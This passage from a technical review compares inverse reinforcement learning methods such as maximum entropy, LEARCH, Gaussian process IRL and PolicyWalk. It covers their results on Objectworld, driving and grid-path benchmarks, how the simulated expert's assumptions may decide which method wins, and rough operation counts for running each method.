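MMPBoost did best on average speed, matching the expert exactly, but videos showed that it sometimes sped in the right lane, which the expert avoided. The researchers had also helped it by starting it with a feature they knew to be relevant. MMPBoost and FIRL had nearly the same share of wrong actions, but their feature distances differed by a factor of 3.5.

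The same researchers tested their Gaussian process method on a 32×32 version of Objectworld, the grid of coloured objects. The reward was positive near objects of two particular colours, negative near only the first, and zero elsewhere. Other colours did not affect the reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. They measured the value lost on the training grid and on four new ones. With 16 or more short demonstrations, the Gaussian process method consistently found rewards that worked as well as the true one. Maximum entropy improved with more data but could not express the combination of colours.

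Levine and colleagues also simulated the driver who slows down near police. On the training roads, with distances divided into discrete steps, the Gaussian process method was only slightly better than FIRL and maximum entropy. On new roads it was much better. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training roads but depended on the wrong features, and testing only on those roads would have missed this. Human demonstrations gave similar results. In their online supplement, they name the Gaussian process method, FIRL and maximum entropy with a penalty favouring few features as the three best for this task. The projection algorithm, MWAL, maximum margin planning, MMPBoost and LEARCH all did worse.

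### LEARCH against maximum entropy

Hengel found the opposite order for LEARCH and maximum entropy. The test used 28×28 grids whose costs were weighted sums of 16 smooth bumps. The bumps moved from grid to grid, but their weights stayed the same. The demonstrations were the lowest-cost paths between random pairs of squares. Each learner trained on between one and 100 demonstrations from each of one, five, ten or 20 grids, then predicted paths on new grids.

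LEARCH needed the fewest demonstrations. Its results improved quickly up to about 15 demonstrations per grid and changed little after that. Maximum entropy needed the most, and with only one training grid it could do worse than random weights. With more grids, its paths followed the demonstrations as closely as LEARCH's did, but LEARCH still recovered the costs more accurately.

Learning had little room to improve the paths, however, because setting all the weights to 1 without any learning produced paths that were, on average, 0.58 squares from the demonstrations. LEARCH starts from these weights, so part of its success with few demonstrations may come from a good starting point. Hengel recommends checking the result in a different setting.

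A second experiment replaced the weighted sums with convolutional networks and used grids with up to three round obstacles. LEARCH again performed best, but its lead was smaller with 800 training grids than with 200. Adding LEARCH's loss to the map before computing the maximum entropy visits improved the results, which suggests that the margin itself helped. None of the learned maps was very accurate, and in one example LEARCH found only one of three obstacles.

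### Does the expert decide the winner?

In Levine and colleagues' simulations, the experts chose actions using a softmax over soft Q-values, as both the Gaussian process and maximum entropy methods assume. Hengel's experts always took the optimal path, as LEARCH assumes. In both cases, the best-performing method was one whose assumption matched the simulated expert.

This probably explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also differed in other ways. Levine and colleagues used nonlinear rewards and stochastic transitions, while Hengel's first experiment used linear costs and deterministic transitions. The highway results with human demonstrations suggest that a softmax model can work even when the demonstrations don't come from a softmax simulator. In the parser experiments, which also used data from people, margin and softmax methods performed about equally well.

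Some learners also had an advantage because they were given the same features that were used to build the true reward. Ratia and colleagues did this, as did Hengel in the linear tests. An engineer working with real drivers doesn't have a list of the features that make up their reward. Objectworld is more demanding because it includes irrelevant features, but its designers chose it to be difficult for linear rewards.

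Most of these problems are also small. Objectworld has 1,024 states, and Hengel's grids have 784. The Pittsburgh and Google Maps studies are valuable exceptions, but they test only route choice.

Recent papers usually compare a new method with only one or two older ones, which can show that the new method is an improvement but gives little evidence of how the classical methods rank against one another. Rusu and colleagues compared their models with linear maximum entropy and a neural network on a 32×32 Objectworld, repeating each test 16 times. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses maximum entropy as its baseline, although its own expert model comes from Ramachandran and Amir.

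### What each method costs to run

Running times from different papers are hard to compare because the computers, programs and stopping rules differ. Counting operations is a rougher but fairer comparison. Suppose a problem has 1,000 states and four actions, each with three possible next states. Each sweep then takes 12,000 operations, and a planning call of 100 sweeps takes 1.2 million.

| Method | Main work | 1,000 states | 10,000 states |
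|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's tabular program | One matrix inverse and one linear program | Over 1 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Abbeel and Ng | 30 planning calls | 36 million | 360 million |
| Maximum causal entropy | 100 gradient steps, each with a backward and a forward pass | 240 million | 2.4 billion |
| PolicyWalk | 1 million samples, with planning for each | 1.2 trillion | 12 trillion |

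The linear program avoids repeated planning but requires a matrix inverse, which takes on the order of $|S|^3 $ operations with standard methods. Zhu and colleagues needed 1.65 seconds for 256 states without using the many zeros in the transition matrices to save time. If the whole running time grew with the cube of the number of states, 1,024 states would take under two minutes and 10,000 states about 27 hours.

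For the other methods, the work in each sweep grows in proportion to the number of states if each action can lead to only a few of them. If any state can follow any other, the work grows with the square of the number of states, so ten times as many states require 100 times as much work. Larger maps may also need more sweeps, because information about a distant goal has to pass through more states.

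Methods that plan once per step can still differ in speed. Maximum margin planning needs only the best path, so it can use a fast route finder, while maximum entropy has to account for many paths. In the parser tests, 100 passes through the data took about eight hours for maximum margin, 10% longer for policy matching and 13 hours for maximum entropy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) adds that the nested loops of maximum entropy IRL can make training unstable as well as slow, especially when states and actions are continuous.

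The figure for PolicyWalk is pessimistic, because it often reuses its previous policy instead of planning from scratch. But its successive samples are very similar, so it may take many of them to provide as much information as one independent sample. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collected a million PolicyWalk samples for its small grids. On a 3×3 grid, it reports that PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds to produce the equivalent of one independent sample, compared with 0.20 seconds for ValueWalk. At that rate, PolicyWalk would take about 14 minutes to produce the equivalent of a thousand independent samples.
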